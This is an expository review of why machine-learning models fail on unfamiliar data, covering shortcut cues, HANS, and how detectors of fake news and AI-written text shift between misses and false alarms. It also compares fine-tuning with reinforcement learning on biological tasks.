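Data from several sources can help a developer distinguish a shortcut from a stable cue. In the example, the shortcut's reliability drops from 95% to 88% between the familiar and neighbouring data, while the stable cue's stays the same. Invariance training uses such differences by penalising a model for relying on cues whose link to the answer varies between training sources. In experiments on text classification, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) found that this method tended to do better on unfamiliar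 data when the shortcut's reliability differed more between sources. With no difference, the method was equivalent to ordinary training.

Removing one shortcut can also make another more harmful. If the example also had a second shortcut that was right in 90% of training cases, that shortcut would have a vote of 2.20. When only the first shortcut misleads, the stable cue and the second shortcut together outvote it by 3.93 to 2.94. If the developer neutralises the second shortcut, the first shortcut outvotes the stable cue by 2.94 to 1.73, and the model gets these cases wrong.

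Alavi found the same effect in photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, some with a watermark. Training that neutralised the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images in which only the watermark was misleading. The training was still worthwhile, because accuracy on the worst-affected group of images rose from 66.5% to 93.4%.

### Noisy labels and irrelevant features

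A model can also learn harmful habits from features that have nothing to do with the answer. Sanyal and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and answers yes if the total is positive. In their setup, a few signal features determine the right answer, and the distribution shift changes only the rest, called nuisance features.

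The theorem has three conditions. The classifier's weights on the n nuisance features it uses must have sizes between τ and M, so that none is negligible. The shift must, on average, push the total against the classifier's answer, by at least γ per unit of weight. And the original total must be small compared with the combined push, nτγ. If C is the largest total among the cases in question and σ measures how much the shift varies in each feature, the probability that the answer flips is at least

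1 − exp(−n(τγ − C/n)² / 2σ²M²)

Suppose the classifier uses 100 nuisance features, each with a weight of 0.1, γ is 0.25 and σ is 0.5. The combined push is 2.5, so a case with a total of 1 falls to −1.5 on average. The formula then gives a probability of at least 98.9% that the answer flips. With 30 nuisance features, the push is 0.75 and the total stays positive on average, so the theorem gives no guarantee that the answer flips.

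Wrong labels in the training data make a classifier use more nuisance features, because a model that fits every training label has to memorise the wrong ones, and the signal features cannot reproduce them. This has little effect on accuracy on familiar data, where the nuisance features vary randomly around zero and their contributions largely cancel. A larger dataset helps the model learn the signal but also contains more wrong labels to memorise. Sanyal and colleagues simulated a task with one signal feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% of the labels flipped. As the dataset grew, accuracy rose on familiar data and fell on unfamiliar data. Without flipped labels, both rose.

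In the simulation, however, Sanyal and colleagues used each trained classifier's weights to move every nuisance feature in the direction that would hurt that classifier. The correlation was inverse when the shift was within 45 degrees of the most damaging direction, and became positive as the angle approached 90 degrees. Random shifts in so many dimensions are nearly always close to 90 degrees from that direction, so the theorem matters only if something aligns the shift with what the model has learned.

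A shortcut can provide that alignment. Sanyal and colleagues trained more than 400 networks on satellite photographs in which the region predicted the label, and corrupted the labels with a probability of 0.5, an extreme rate. Among networks that fitted all the noisy labels, those with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to have lower accuracy on unfamiliar data. The correlation was positive when the labels were clean, and almost zero when the labels were noisy but the region did not predict them. In these experiments, the inverse correlation therefore required both the noise and the shortcut.

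In the two-cue example, the 15% of cases that the stable cue gets wrong correspond to the noise. If the stable cue were always right, a model that followed a shortcut that is right 95% of the time would lose 5q points in training, so training would not favour the shortcut.

### Language inference and the HANS test

The best-known shortcut in text comes from natural language inference. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on the MNLI collection answered "follows" whenever the second sentence reused words from the first. They described three versions of this habit:

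| Habit | Assumption | Example where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A sentence implies any sentence built from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | A sentence implies any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not imply "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | A sentence implies any complete phrase or clause within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The artist slept" |

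In MNLI, lexical overlap gives the right answer for 2,158 pairs and the wrong one for 261, an accuracy of 89% when it applies. McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a test set of 30,000 pairs generated from templates, in which the three habits are right exactly half the time.

BERT, then one of the best models available, scored 84% on the MNLI test set after training on MNLI. On HANS, BERT and three other models trained on MNLI were nearly perfect when the second sentence followed from the first. When it did not, they scored below 10% in most cases, although guessing would have given 50%. Crowd workers scored 76% on a sample of HANS and linguists scored 97%, so the test was harder than MNLI for ordinary readers. But the crowd workers did about equally well on both kinds of pair (75% and 77%), so difficulty does not explain the models' lopsided errors.

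The pairs to which lexical overlap strictly applies make up only 0.6% of MNLI's 392,702 training examples, so a model's MNLI score depends very little on how it handles them. This makes HANS look more like underspecification than misspecification. Two other results support this reading. Teney and colleagues cite a later study in which BERT models trained with different random seeds had similar MNLI scores but widely different HANS scores. And when McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS, while its MNLI score rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%. BERT could learn the right rule, but training on MNLI alone did little to favour it. Partial overlap between sentences may still help on many other MNLI pairs, so some misspecification is possible too.

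Newer models still have these habits, but to a lesser degree. The largest OLMo2 model that Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned on SNLI still got a third of the HANS pairs wrong. Alavi tried to break the habits by training on rewritten MNLI examples, and using all 12 types of rewrite raised HANS accuracy from 59.0% to 64.7%.

### Shortcut or memorised neighbour?

A model may also fail on unfamiliar data because it has memorised training examples and copies the answer of the nearest one. Such a model needs training data that cover more kinds of input, while a model that relies on a shortcut cue needs examples in which that cue points to the wrong answer, or inputs with the cue removed.

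A model that copies answers from similar training examples should become less accurate as test items become less similar to the training data, as Qiu's RNA networks did. If a model relies on a shortcut, its accuracy should instead depend on whether the cue agrees with the right answer, even for items that closely resemble the training data.

A model with no useful similar examples to draw on should score about 50% on a balanced yes-or-no test. BERT scored 0% on HANS pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators", which suggests that it was applying a rule consistently. However, a model could also score 0% by copying answers from very similar sentences with the opposite label.

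Leaving some kinds of example out of training gives stronger evidence. To check whether BERT had improved only by memorising templates, McCoy and colleagues repeated the extra training with six of the 30 templates left out at a time. BERT scored 100% on subject–object swaps even when it had seen none in training, so it had learned more than the templates. But when passive sentences that imply the second sentence were left out, its accuracy on them fell from 100% to 0%. The training data still contained passives that did not imply the second sentence, and BERT had probably learned a new shortcut from them, that passives never imply it.

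The most direct test of whether a model relies on a cue is to remove it and see whether the prediction changes. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this test for text classifiers. In MNLI, for instance, the odds that two sentences contradict each other are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present, but this does not show that a model uses the word. One language model rewrites pairs to remove a cue while keeping the relationship between the sentences, and another checks that the relationship has survived. The method then measures how far the classifier's probability for the label associated with the cue falls. Because the edits are as small as possible, the pairs stay about as similar to the training data as before, so a fall is better evidence of a shortcut than of copying.

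Of ten cues that correlated with the answer in MNLI, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. On a sentiment task, Ravuru and Srivastava found no cue that the models relied on, although some cues correlated with the answers. A cue's correlation with the answer in the training data is therefore not enough to show that a particular model uses it as a shortcut.

### Hiding the shortcut

If a cue lies outside the part of the input that matters, a developer can hide it from the model. Yang and colleagues tested this on models that solve problems in steps. In ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes all its working in one text and can read all of it at every step. A recursive model solves each subproblem in a fresh text and passes back only the answer.

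Yang and colleagues trained the same small network as a chain-of-thought model and as a recursive model on the same nested arithmetic problems, keeping only the last digit of each result. In add(square(double(2)), 1), for example, doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. On familiar problems the two models were about equally accurate once they had enough training data, although the recursive model needed fewer examples. Yang and colleagues also prove that a chain-of-thought model can imitate a recursive one with only a constant-factor increase in size, so reading everything is only a small disadvantage on familiar data.

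On problems whose working was 1.25 to 1.5 times as long as the longest in training, the recursive model scored 99.3% and the chain-of-thought model 24.5%. To find out why, Yang and colleagues trained both models on problems whose final answer always equalled a value from an earlier subproblem. Only the chain-of-thought model still had that value in its context, so only it could copy the value instead of doing the arithmetic. Both models scored 100% on familiar problems. When the final answer no longer matched the earlier value, the recursive model scored 87.3% and the chain-of-thought model 7.0%. The chain-of-thought model gave the earlier value in 92.7% of cases, so nearly all its errors came from copying rather than failed arithmetic.

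Yang and colleagues' guarantee covers subproblems that appeared in training, even inside a new, larger problem, but not new subproblems. In the longest test problems, some subproblems were longer than any in training, and the recursive model's accuracy fell to 76.4%. The remedy also requires the developer to know which information is irrelevant. That is easy in arithmetic, but the HANS shortcuts depend on the same words that a model needs to judge the sentence pair, so hiding those words would also remove information the model needs.

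### A simple score can favour the wrong training data

Developers would like a score that identifies good training data even when they don't know which cues matter. One proposal is to measure how much structure a model can learn from a dataset, on the assumption that more structure leads to better results on unfamiliar data. *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (Li, 2026) presents two sets of artificial sequences for which this assumption fails.

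Each sequence had a long background section followed by a short section with two key symbols, and the task was to say whether the two symbols belonged to the same group. Dataset A had a highly regular background, but its key symbols were informative in only 10% of sequences. Dataset B had a less regular background and informative symbols in 95%. Li trained a small language model on each dataset and scored the datasets mainly by how well their models predicted held-back sequences. Li then froze each model, trained a small classifier on its internal state to do the task, and tested the classifier on sequences with altered backgrounds.

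The score ranked A above B in all three training runs. On the altered sequences, B was 24.9 and 47.4 points more accurate in two of the runs and 0.6 points less accurate in the third. When Li made the key symbols equally informative in both datasets, the score still ranked A above B, but the average difference in accuracy shrank to 0.6 points. The score had mostly measured the regularity of the background, which did not help with the task.

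The case is artificial, since Li designed the datasets so that the score would not match performance on the task. It shows that a dataset can rank first for learnable structure and still produce the less accurate model on unfamiliar data, but three runs with one type of model are too few to tell how often such scores mislead in practice.

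## Do models miss more cases or raise more false alarms on unfamiliar data?

Models can miss more cases or raise more false alarms on unfamiliar data. On new topics, a fake-news classifier still found 95% of the fake articles, but the share of genuine articles it wrongly flagged rose nearly tenfold. On reviews by unfamiliar language models, a detector of AI-written peer reviews missed a third of the AI-written ones, though almost everything it flagged was AI-written. Prevalence often changes at the same time, and its effect on precision has to be separated from that of the model's errors.

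### What prevalence does to precision

Suppose a test set has N items and a share p of them are true items. The model has a recall of R and flags a share F of the other items, which is its false-positive rate. It therefore flags pRN items rightly and (1 − p)FN wrongly. Precision is the number of right flags divided by the number of all flags, and N cancels:

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

Suppose a classifier has a recall of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. In 1,000 items with a prevalence of 0.461, it flags 438 of the 461 positives and 27 of the 539 negatives, so its precision is 438/465, or 0.94. If the prevalence is 0.119, it flags 113 of the 119 positives and 44 of the 881 negatives, and its precision falls to 113/157, or 0.72. Its recall and false-positive rate are the same in both cases, but the second set has many more negatives that it can wrongly flag.

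The same formula can be written as a ratio:

right flags / wrong flags = [p / (1 − p)] × [R / F]

Only the part in the first brackets depends on prevalence, and only the part in the second depends on how the model treats the items. Because the two parts are multiplied, a change in one makes a change in the other more or less harmful.

### More false alarms on new topics

In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) audited a popular dataset for training fake-news classifiers. It pairs 21,417 genuine articles, all from the news agency Reuters, with 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged, so the two groups differ in house style as well as in truth. Verma removed the most obvious giveaways, such as the agency's name, and deleted duplicates, leaving 38,826 articles.

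Verma then trained a linear classifier on counts of words and word pairs and tested it in three ways. One was an ordinary random split. In another, the classifier trained on genuine political news and was tested on genuine world news, and the fake articles in the two sets also came from different subject categories. In the third, it trained on older articles and was tested on newer ones. Fake articles are the true items here:

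| | Random split | New topics | Later dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of fakes | 0.461 | 0.119 | 0.113 |
| Precision | 0.993 | 0.701 | 0.967 |
| Recall | 0.988 | 0.950 | 0.988 |
| False-positive rate | 0.6% | 5.5% | 0.4% |

The last row is a calculation from Verma's figures. On the random split, the classifier flagged 24 of 4,186 genuine articles, or 0.6%. For the other two tests, the rate follows from solving the precision formula for F, with P as the precision:

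F = pR(1 − P) / ((1 − p)P)

For the new topics, the false alarm rate is (0.119 × 0.950 × 0.299) / (0.881 × 0.701), or 5.5%. Verma also reports a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of genuine articles left unflagged) of 0.9475, which implies the same rate.

Lower prevalence alone explains little of the fall in precision. If only prevalence had fallen, and the classifier had kept its original recall and false-positive rate, precision would have been near 0.96. If prevalence had stayed at 0.461 and only recall and the false-positive rate had changed, precision would have been 0.94. Together, the two changes reduced it to 0.70. The random split had 147 correct flags for every false alarm. Lower prevalence divided that ratio by about 6 and the classifier's worse performance divided it by about 10, leaving 2.3.

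The split by date is a check on this calculation. Prevalence also fell to about a quarter of its original value in that split, but the false-positive rate did not rise and precision stayed at 0.967.

F1 dropped from 0.991 to 0.807 on the new topics. Verma attributes most of this drop to the lower prevalence and the threshold, and interprets the fall in precision as a sign that the threshold no longer suits that prevalence. When Verma resampled the genuine articles to restore the original prevalence, F1 rose to 0.943, recovering about three quarters of the loss. But lowering only the prevalence on the random split reduces F1 by less than 0.02. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the effects multiply, so low prevalence reduces F1 substantially only once the false-positive rate has risen. The size of the prevalence effect therefore depends on which change we make first, and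 it would be misleading to call the drop mainly a prevalence effect.

### More missed cases with new generators

Work on peer reviews shows the opposite pattern. *Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) introduces a detector that classifies reviews of scientific papers as human-written, AI-written, or human-written but polished by a language model. The detector splits each review into claims and compares them with the claims in three AI-written reviews of the same paper, on the premise that different language models tend to make similar points about a paper while human reviewers make more varied ones. It also uses statistics about the wording, such as how predictable each word is.

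The data came from reviews of 800 papers submitted to two machine learning conferences, with four language models writing and polishing the machine versions. Duarte and colleagues then tested the detector on reviews by three other language models, once with the original prompt and once with new prompts. These are the results for the AI-written class:

| | Familiar models and prompt | New models | New models and prompts |
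|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

The detector missed about 34% of AI-written reviews, up from 9%, while its flags became slightly more reliable. According to Duarte and colleagues, uncertain reviews tend to end up in the polished class. They welcome this because a false accusation harms an honest reviewer. They also argue that the polished class has not become a catch-all for uncertain reviews, since its precision and recall were both still about 0.76 with new models and prompts.

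Precision on the human class fell from 0.75 to 0.42, so more than half of the reviews that the detector labelled human-written were AI-written or AI-polished. The shift would matter little to a conference that used the detector only to accuse reviewers of using AI, but it would badly mislead one that used it to certify reviews as human.

When Duarte and colleagues had familiar models write the reviews under test and unfamiliar models write the three comparison reviews, recall was 0.92, so the loss of recall came from the reviews under test. When they moved to a medical imaging conference but kept the same generating models, F1 was about as high as before or slightly higher. This was a mild change of subject, because the new conference still published mostly deep learning work.

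### Confident false alarms

A change of subject greatly affects other detectors of AI-written text. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa on MAGE, a benchmark with human and machine texts from ten domains, including news summaries, stories and reviews. They trained on nine domains and tested on the tenth, holding out each domain in turn. The generating models stayed the same, so only the subject and genre changed.

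In these tests, the detector's errors on unfamiliar domains were almost entirely false alarms. It gave 3,019 of 5,000 human texts (60.4%) a probability of at least 0.95 of being machine-written. Of all its scores, 99.4% were below 0.05 or above 0.95, and 69% of these confident scores were correct. That implies about 3,100 confident errors, all but about 100 of which were human texts labelled as machine text.

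AUROC, the most common summary score for detectors, largely hides this problem. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. *CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026) describes AUROC more plainly as the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human text. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means that human texts tend to score higher than AI texts. Prevalence does not affect AUROC.

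The detector's AUROC fell only from 0.982 on familiar data to an average of 0.934 on the held-out MAGE domains. Shen and colleagues also measured recall at a threshold where the detector flags only 1% of human texts. Recall fell much further, from 80% on familiar data to an average of 59% on the held-out domains and 27% on the worst one, a set of news texts.

The mismatch between AUROC and recall at a low false-positive rate is larger when a detector is tested on a different benchmark. A detector trained on the MIRAGE benchmark had an AUROC of 0.920 on another benchmark, FAID, but its recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 4.2%. Suppose that 8 of 100 human texts score higher than every machine text and the other 92 score lower than every machine text. A random machine text then scores higher than a random human text 92% of the time, so AUROC is 0.92. But to flag only one human text, the threshold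 must be above the other seven high-scoring ones, and therefore above every machine text, so recall is zero. A small group of human texts with very high scores barely changes AUROC, but it makes the detector useless to a school that can tolerate few false accusations.

Shen and colleagues also found a reversal. FAID is the name of both a benchmark of academic writing and the detector that its developers built for it. The detector has to tell human, machine and mixed text apart. Its training data come from student theses and paper abstracts, and the unfamiliar domain is essays for the IELTS English test. The figures are accuracies in percent:

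| Test set | FAID | Plain RoBERTa | Gain of FAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar domains and generators | 95.6 | 93.7 | +1.9 |
| New generators | 93.3 | 92.7 | +0.6 |
| New domain | 62.8 | 72.7 | −9.9 |
| New domain and new generators | 66.6 | 67.7 | −1.1 |

FAID, the specialised detector, beats RoBERTa on familiar data but trails it by almost ten points on essays. RoBERTa's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 to 1.5 points across training runs, depending on the test set, so the differences in the two rows with new generators could be chance. Shen and colleagues copied FAID's scores from its developers' paper instead of running it themselves, which makes small differences even less certain but is unlikely to explain a gap of almost ten points. Accuracy over three classes doesn't show whether FAID's extra errors were false alarms or misses.

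### A lost ranking or a misplaced threshold

Precision or recall can drop for two different reasons. The model may still score most true items above the others, but with all the scores shifted so that the old threshold is in the wrong place. Or it may no longer rank true items above the others, in which case no threshold will help.

In Ozaman's work on Kazakh, one detector's false alarms came almost entirely from a misplaced threshold. For *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), Ozaman collected 3,811 human passages from before ChatGPT's release and machine text from nine generators, then fine-tuned several detectors on part of the collection. The detector, based on the multilingual model mDeBERTa, had an AUROC of 0.998 on test passages from familiar generators, but at its default threshold of 0.5 it flagged 7.6% of the human passages. Ozaman then set a new threshold at which it flagged 1%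 of 391 human passages on topics absent from training. On the test passages, it now flagged 0.8% of the human text and still caught 98.8% of the machine text from familiar generators.

At the other extreme, Zhou and Zhan tested detectors on short social-media posts about disasters. Across 14 combinations of detection method and language model, AUROC ranged from 0.402 to 0.517, so the scores barely distinguished AI posts from human ones. With thresholds chosen on posts about other disasters to keep false alarms low, the best of the 14 detected 3.6% of the AI posts. Verma found similarly weak results for classifiers trained on the Reuters collection and tested on short political statements from a different source. AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.57, and all three classifiers were less accurate than a rule that called every statement true.

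Verma's test on new topics lies between these extremes. The linear classifier's AUROC fell from 0.9995 to 0.9872, a small loss of ranking ability. The best possible threshold would have raised its F1 from 0.807 to 0.889. Verma measures the loss of ranking ability by the 5.2-point fall in average precision, which averages precision over all thresholds. This measure depends on prevalence, because a random ranking has an average precision equal to the prevalence, although Verma describes it as immune to changes in prevalence. AUROC is therefore safer evidence that the ranking got worse.

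Verma also fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT, on the same articles. It beat the linear classifier on the random split, with an F1 of 0.999 against 0.991, but did much worse on new topics, with 0.259 against 0.807. Its recall on new topics was 0.999 and its precision 0.149, which implies that it flagged about 77% of the genuine articles. Its AUROC was still 0.965, and its F1 would have been 0.802 with the best possible threshold, so most of the drop came from the threshold. But the linear classifier would have reached 0.889 with its own best threshold, so DistilBERT would still have done worse. DistilBERT's F1 on held-back articles from its training topics was 0.9995, so testing on familiar topics did not reveal the problem.

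Sem-Detect also seems to miss cases mostly because of its decision rule, which picks the class with the highest score. When Duarte and colleagues merged the human and polished classes and asked only whether a review was AI-written, recall at a 1% false-positive rate held up on the new models. The detector still scored AI-written reviews higher on the AI-written class than other reviews, but it often gave them an even higher score for the polished class.

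Recall at a 1% false-positive rate can hide a misplaced threshold. Zhou and Zhan point out that researchers often read this figure off the test set's own curve, which means they choose the threshold using the test labels. A user has to fix the threshold beforehand. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) set a threshold for each of eight detectors that flagged at most 5% of the human texts in a development set, then kept that threshold for other benchmarks. On one, DetectRL-X, the false-positive rate ranged from 3.87% to 30.20%, depending on the detector. Shen and colleagues' 4.2% was read from the test set's own curve, so it reflects poor ranking among the highest scores, and moving the threshold would not improve it.

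### What decides the direction

Different models can fail in opposite ways on the same unfamiliar data. Ozaman ran five public detectors, all trained on English, on the same Kazakh passages at their default thresholds. HC3 flagged none of the human or machine text. TMR flagged 81.4% of the human passages but only 52.2% of the machine text from the four main generators. Its AUROC was 0.292, which means it tended to score human text as more machine-like than machine text.

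The balance between missed cases and false alarms depends most directly on the detector's threshold. Ozaman's mDeBERTa detector was not trained on text from KazLLM, a language model built in Kazakhstan. At the default threshold, it caught 85.9% of KazLLM's passages and wrongly flagged 7.6% of human ones. At a stricter threshold, it caught 47.1% and wrongly flagged 0.8%. The same detector could therefore be reported as prone to false alarms or to missed cases, depending on the threshold. Training data can also shift the balance. When Duarte and colleagues added two more language models to Sem-Detect's training set, recall on unfamiliar reviews rose from 0.65 to 0.73, but precision fell from 0.96 to 0.88.

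With fixed thresholds, the same shift can push one detector's false alarm rate above its target and another's below it. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) set thresholds that flag 5% of 200-token human texts as machine-written (tokens are words or pieces of words), then applied them to 10-token texts. Binoculars, which compares how unlikely a text is under one language model with how unlikely a second model's predictions are under that same model, flagged 29% of the short human texts. A simpler score based only on how predictable the text is flagged 1%.

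The rate is higher because these scores are averages over tokens, and an average over a quarter as many tokens has twice the spread. Suppose the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean score of long human texts, so that 1% of them exceed it. For texts a quarter as long, the same threshold is only 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and 12.2% exceed it. This assumes the mean is the same for short texts. With the simpler score, the mean for short human texts was further below the threshold, which more than offset the wider spread.

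Whether a model misses more cases or raises more false alarms also depends on which class the unfamiliar items resemble. In Ozaman's training data, 18.5% of machine passages had fewer than 120 words, compared with 0.5% of human passages. The mDeBERTa detector therefore learned to associate short passages with machine text. When Ozaman cut human passages to their first 50 words, the share that the detector flagged at the default threshold rose from 7.6% to 24.4%. Adding text from KazLLM and another Kazakh model, Sherkala, to the training data raised the share of 50-word human excerpts flagged to 82.2%, because Sherkala writes the shortest passages.

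Other surface features can have the same effect. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) set its detection thresholds to give a 1% false-positive rate on benchmark text, but found higher rates on real web pages. The false alarms clustered on particular websites, which suggests that the detectors were reacting to page templates. Sem-Detect made the opposite error, because reviews by the new language models resembled human reviews that a model had polished.

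A model may fall back on a default answer when an item resembles nothing in its training data. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets, including Amazon reviews, and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar data. The predictions moved towards a constant, usually close to the best prediction possible without the input. For a classifier, that prediction gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the training data.

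Each layer of a network multiplies its input by learned weights and then adds learned constants. Unfamiliar inputs matched the weights poorly, so the signal shrank from layer to layer and the constants came to dominate the output. Kang and colleagues tested this on image networks by setting the signal in a late layer to zero, and the resulting output was close to the mix of answers in the training data.

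If a classifier's output on very unfamiliar items drifts to 0.6 because 60% of its training items were positive, a threshold of 0.5 will flag all of them, whereas if only 40% were positive, it will flag none. Recall and the false-positive rate then move together, towards 100% or towards zero. HC3's failure to flag any Kazakh text would fit this account, although Ozaman did not test for it. DistilBERT's many false alarms on new topics might also fit, because Verma's article counts imply that about 60% of the articles in its training pool were fake, compared with only 12% of the test articles.

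Kang and colleagues found exceptions to this account, including images deliberately altered to fool the network. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes the opposite behaviour, where a network continues the last straight-line trend it learned and its output becomes more extreme as inputs become less familiar. The MAGE detector does not fit the account either. If its scores had drifted towards the training mix, many of the human texts from new domains would have had middling scores, but almost none did. Those texts probably contained cues that the detector had learned to associate strongly with machine writing, so its high confidence did not reveal that they were unfamiliar.

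## What does further training on one task do to performance on other data?

Further training on one task usually improves a model on data like its new training examples. On other data, it often helps at first and then starts to hurt, and a model that already did well on that data can lose the most. Training a model to imitate example answers tends to harm its performance on other data more than rewarding it for correct answers does, but the difference depends on how far the other data are from the task.

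### Imitating answers and rewarding them

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer gives the model questions with example answers and adjusts its parameters to make those answers more probable. A language model writes one token at a time, so training minimises

loss = −Σ ln P(next token of the example | question and earlier tokens)

A token that the model assigns a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one it assigns 0.1 adds 2.30. Every token in the example contributes to the loss, so training pushes the model towards the example's wording and layout as well as its conclusion.

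In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more probable. Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model writes four answers, and the one correct answer gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct answer an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Developers therefore usually start with a supervised warm-up. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level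 Optimization*, found training unstable without one.

### Distorted features

In 2022, Ananya Kumar and colleagues at Stanford University proposed the best-known theory of why fine-tuning hurts performance on unfamiliar data. They studied the usual way of turning a pre-trained network into a classifier, which is to replace the final layer with a new, random one and then train the whole network. At first the new layer produces large errors, and training corrects them partly by changing the layers below. The outputs of those layers change only for the kinds of input in the training data, so the final layer, which is trained on the changed outputs, works less well on other inputs.

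A toy model shows the effect. It computes v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), and the correct output is x₁ + x₂. Pre-training has already found the right features, b₁ = b₂ = 1, while the new final layer starts at v = 0. In every training example x₂ is zero, so b₂ never changes. Gradient descent in small steps raises v and b₁ together and keeps v² − b₁² at its starting value of −1. It stops when v × b₁ = 1, at v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. The model now gets every training example right, but if x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, it outputs 0.79 instead of 1.

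The remedy is to train the final layer alone first, then the whole model. In the example, the first stage raises v to 1 and leaves b₁ at 1, so no error remains and the second stage changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues found that, on average across ten image datasets, ordinary fine-tuning beat training only the final layer by about 2 points on familiar data but trailed it by about 7 on unfamiliar data. The two-stage method beat ordinary fine-tuning by about 1 point on familiar data and 10 on unfamiliar data.

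The theory fits classifiers such as fine-tuned BERT better than today's language models. A model that writes its answers as text normally keeps its pre-trained output layer, so it has no random layer to cause the initial errors. These models can still get worse on unfamiliar data as fine-tuning continues, so distortion caused by a new final layer cannot be the whole explanation.

### More epochs on biological tasks

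Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest controlled study of this effect in biology, *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*. They trained more than 100 models, most of them from two small Qwen3 language models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each language model also received input from a frozen network trained on DNA, gene activity or proteins.

Every task had its own kind of unfamiliar data:

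| Task | Question | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| DNA | Which disease does this mutation contribute to, given the molecular pathway it affects? | Pathways absent from training |
| RNA | Which of five genes is the best drug target for this disease and cell type? | Hepatoblastoma, a liver cancer (training used four other diseases) |
| Protein | What does this protein do? | Two species absent from training |

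They then fine-tuned the models on example answers for between 1 and 32 epochs. These are the accuracies of the smaller model on the DNA task:

| Epochs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar pathways | 0.562 | 0.724 | 0.838 | 0.866 | 0.893 | 0.907 | 0.879 |
| New pathways | 0.576 | 0.681 | 0.714 | 0.736 | 0.725 | 0.703 | 0.687 |

Between 4 and 16 epochs of fine-tuning, the model gained 4 points on familiar pathways but lost 3 on new ones. It never did worse on new pathways than before fine-tuning, though, and after 32 epochs it was still 11 points better. (The paper's text gives accuracy on familiar pathways after one epoch as about 0.68, which looks like the figure for new pathways.)

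The drop in accuracy is also small given how little test data there is. The DNA benchmark has only 1,449 examples, so the test sets can have a few hundred at most, and an accuracy of 0.70 on 300 examples has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. However, accuracy fell steadily over three successive doublings, which makes chance alone a less likely explanation.

Fesser and colleagues describe accuracy on familiar data as consistently peaking later than accuracy on unfamiliar data across models and tasks, but in their figures this happened in only four of the six combinations of model and task. With the larger model on DNA, both peaked at 4 epochs. With the smaller model on RNA, accuracy on the unfamiliar disease peaked at 8 epochs, after accuracy on familiar diseases had peaked.

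The largest reversal came from a different split of the RNA task, in which the unfamiliar data were three types of immune cell instead of a disease. Going from one epoch to four raised the smaller model's accuracy on familiar cell types from 54.7% to 58.7% but cut it on the new types from 60.8% to 39.2%. The test set for the new types had only 102 items, but a fall of more than 20 points is far too large to be sampling noise.

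Fesser and colleagues trained protein models for a single epoch on between 4,000 and 20,000 examples to see whether more data had the same effect as more epochs. The smaller model's score rose from 0.178 to 0.250 on familiar species and from 0.122 to 0.222 on new ones. The larger model's score on new species rose from 0.237 to 0.308. Both models improved little after about half the data, but neither showed the decline that came with many epochs.

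This makes extra data safer than extra epochs, although the comparison is uneven because data grew fivefold and epochs grew 32-fold. The smaller protein model also improved on new species over the first four epochs, from 0.220 to 0.278, and began to decline only at eight. The larger model began to decline at four epochs, so the difference between adding data and adding epochs is clearer for that model.

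### What rewards recover

Fesser and colleagues next applied reinforcement learning to their best fine-tuned models. The table gives accuracy before it and after 16 epochs of it:

| Model | Familiar, before | Familiar, after | Unfamiliar, before | Unfamiliar, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA, 1.7 billion parameters | 0.893 | 0.924 | 0.725 | 0.815 |
| DNA, 4 billion | 0.890 | 0.952 | 0.755 | 0.838 |
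| RNA, 1.7 billion | 0.875 | 0.785 | 0.547 | 0.689 |
| RNA, 4 billion | 0.903 | 0.914 | 0.627 | 0.745 |

All four models improved on unfamiliar data by more than they had lost to excess fine-tuning. The size of the improvement on DNA is uncertain. The paper's text gives it as about 0.05, but the figures above imply 0.08 to 0.09, and another of the paper's tables lists 0.893 on new pathways for what appears to be the same small model. The claim that rewards improve scores on both familiar and unfamiliar data does not hold for the smaller RNA model, which gained 14 points on the unfamiliar disease but lost 9 on the familiar ones.

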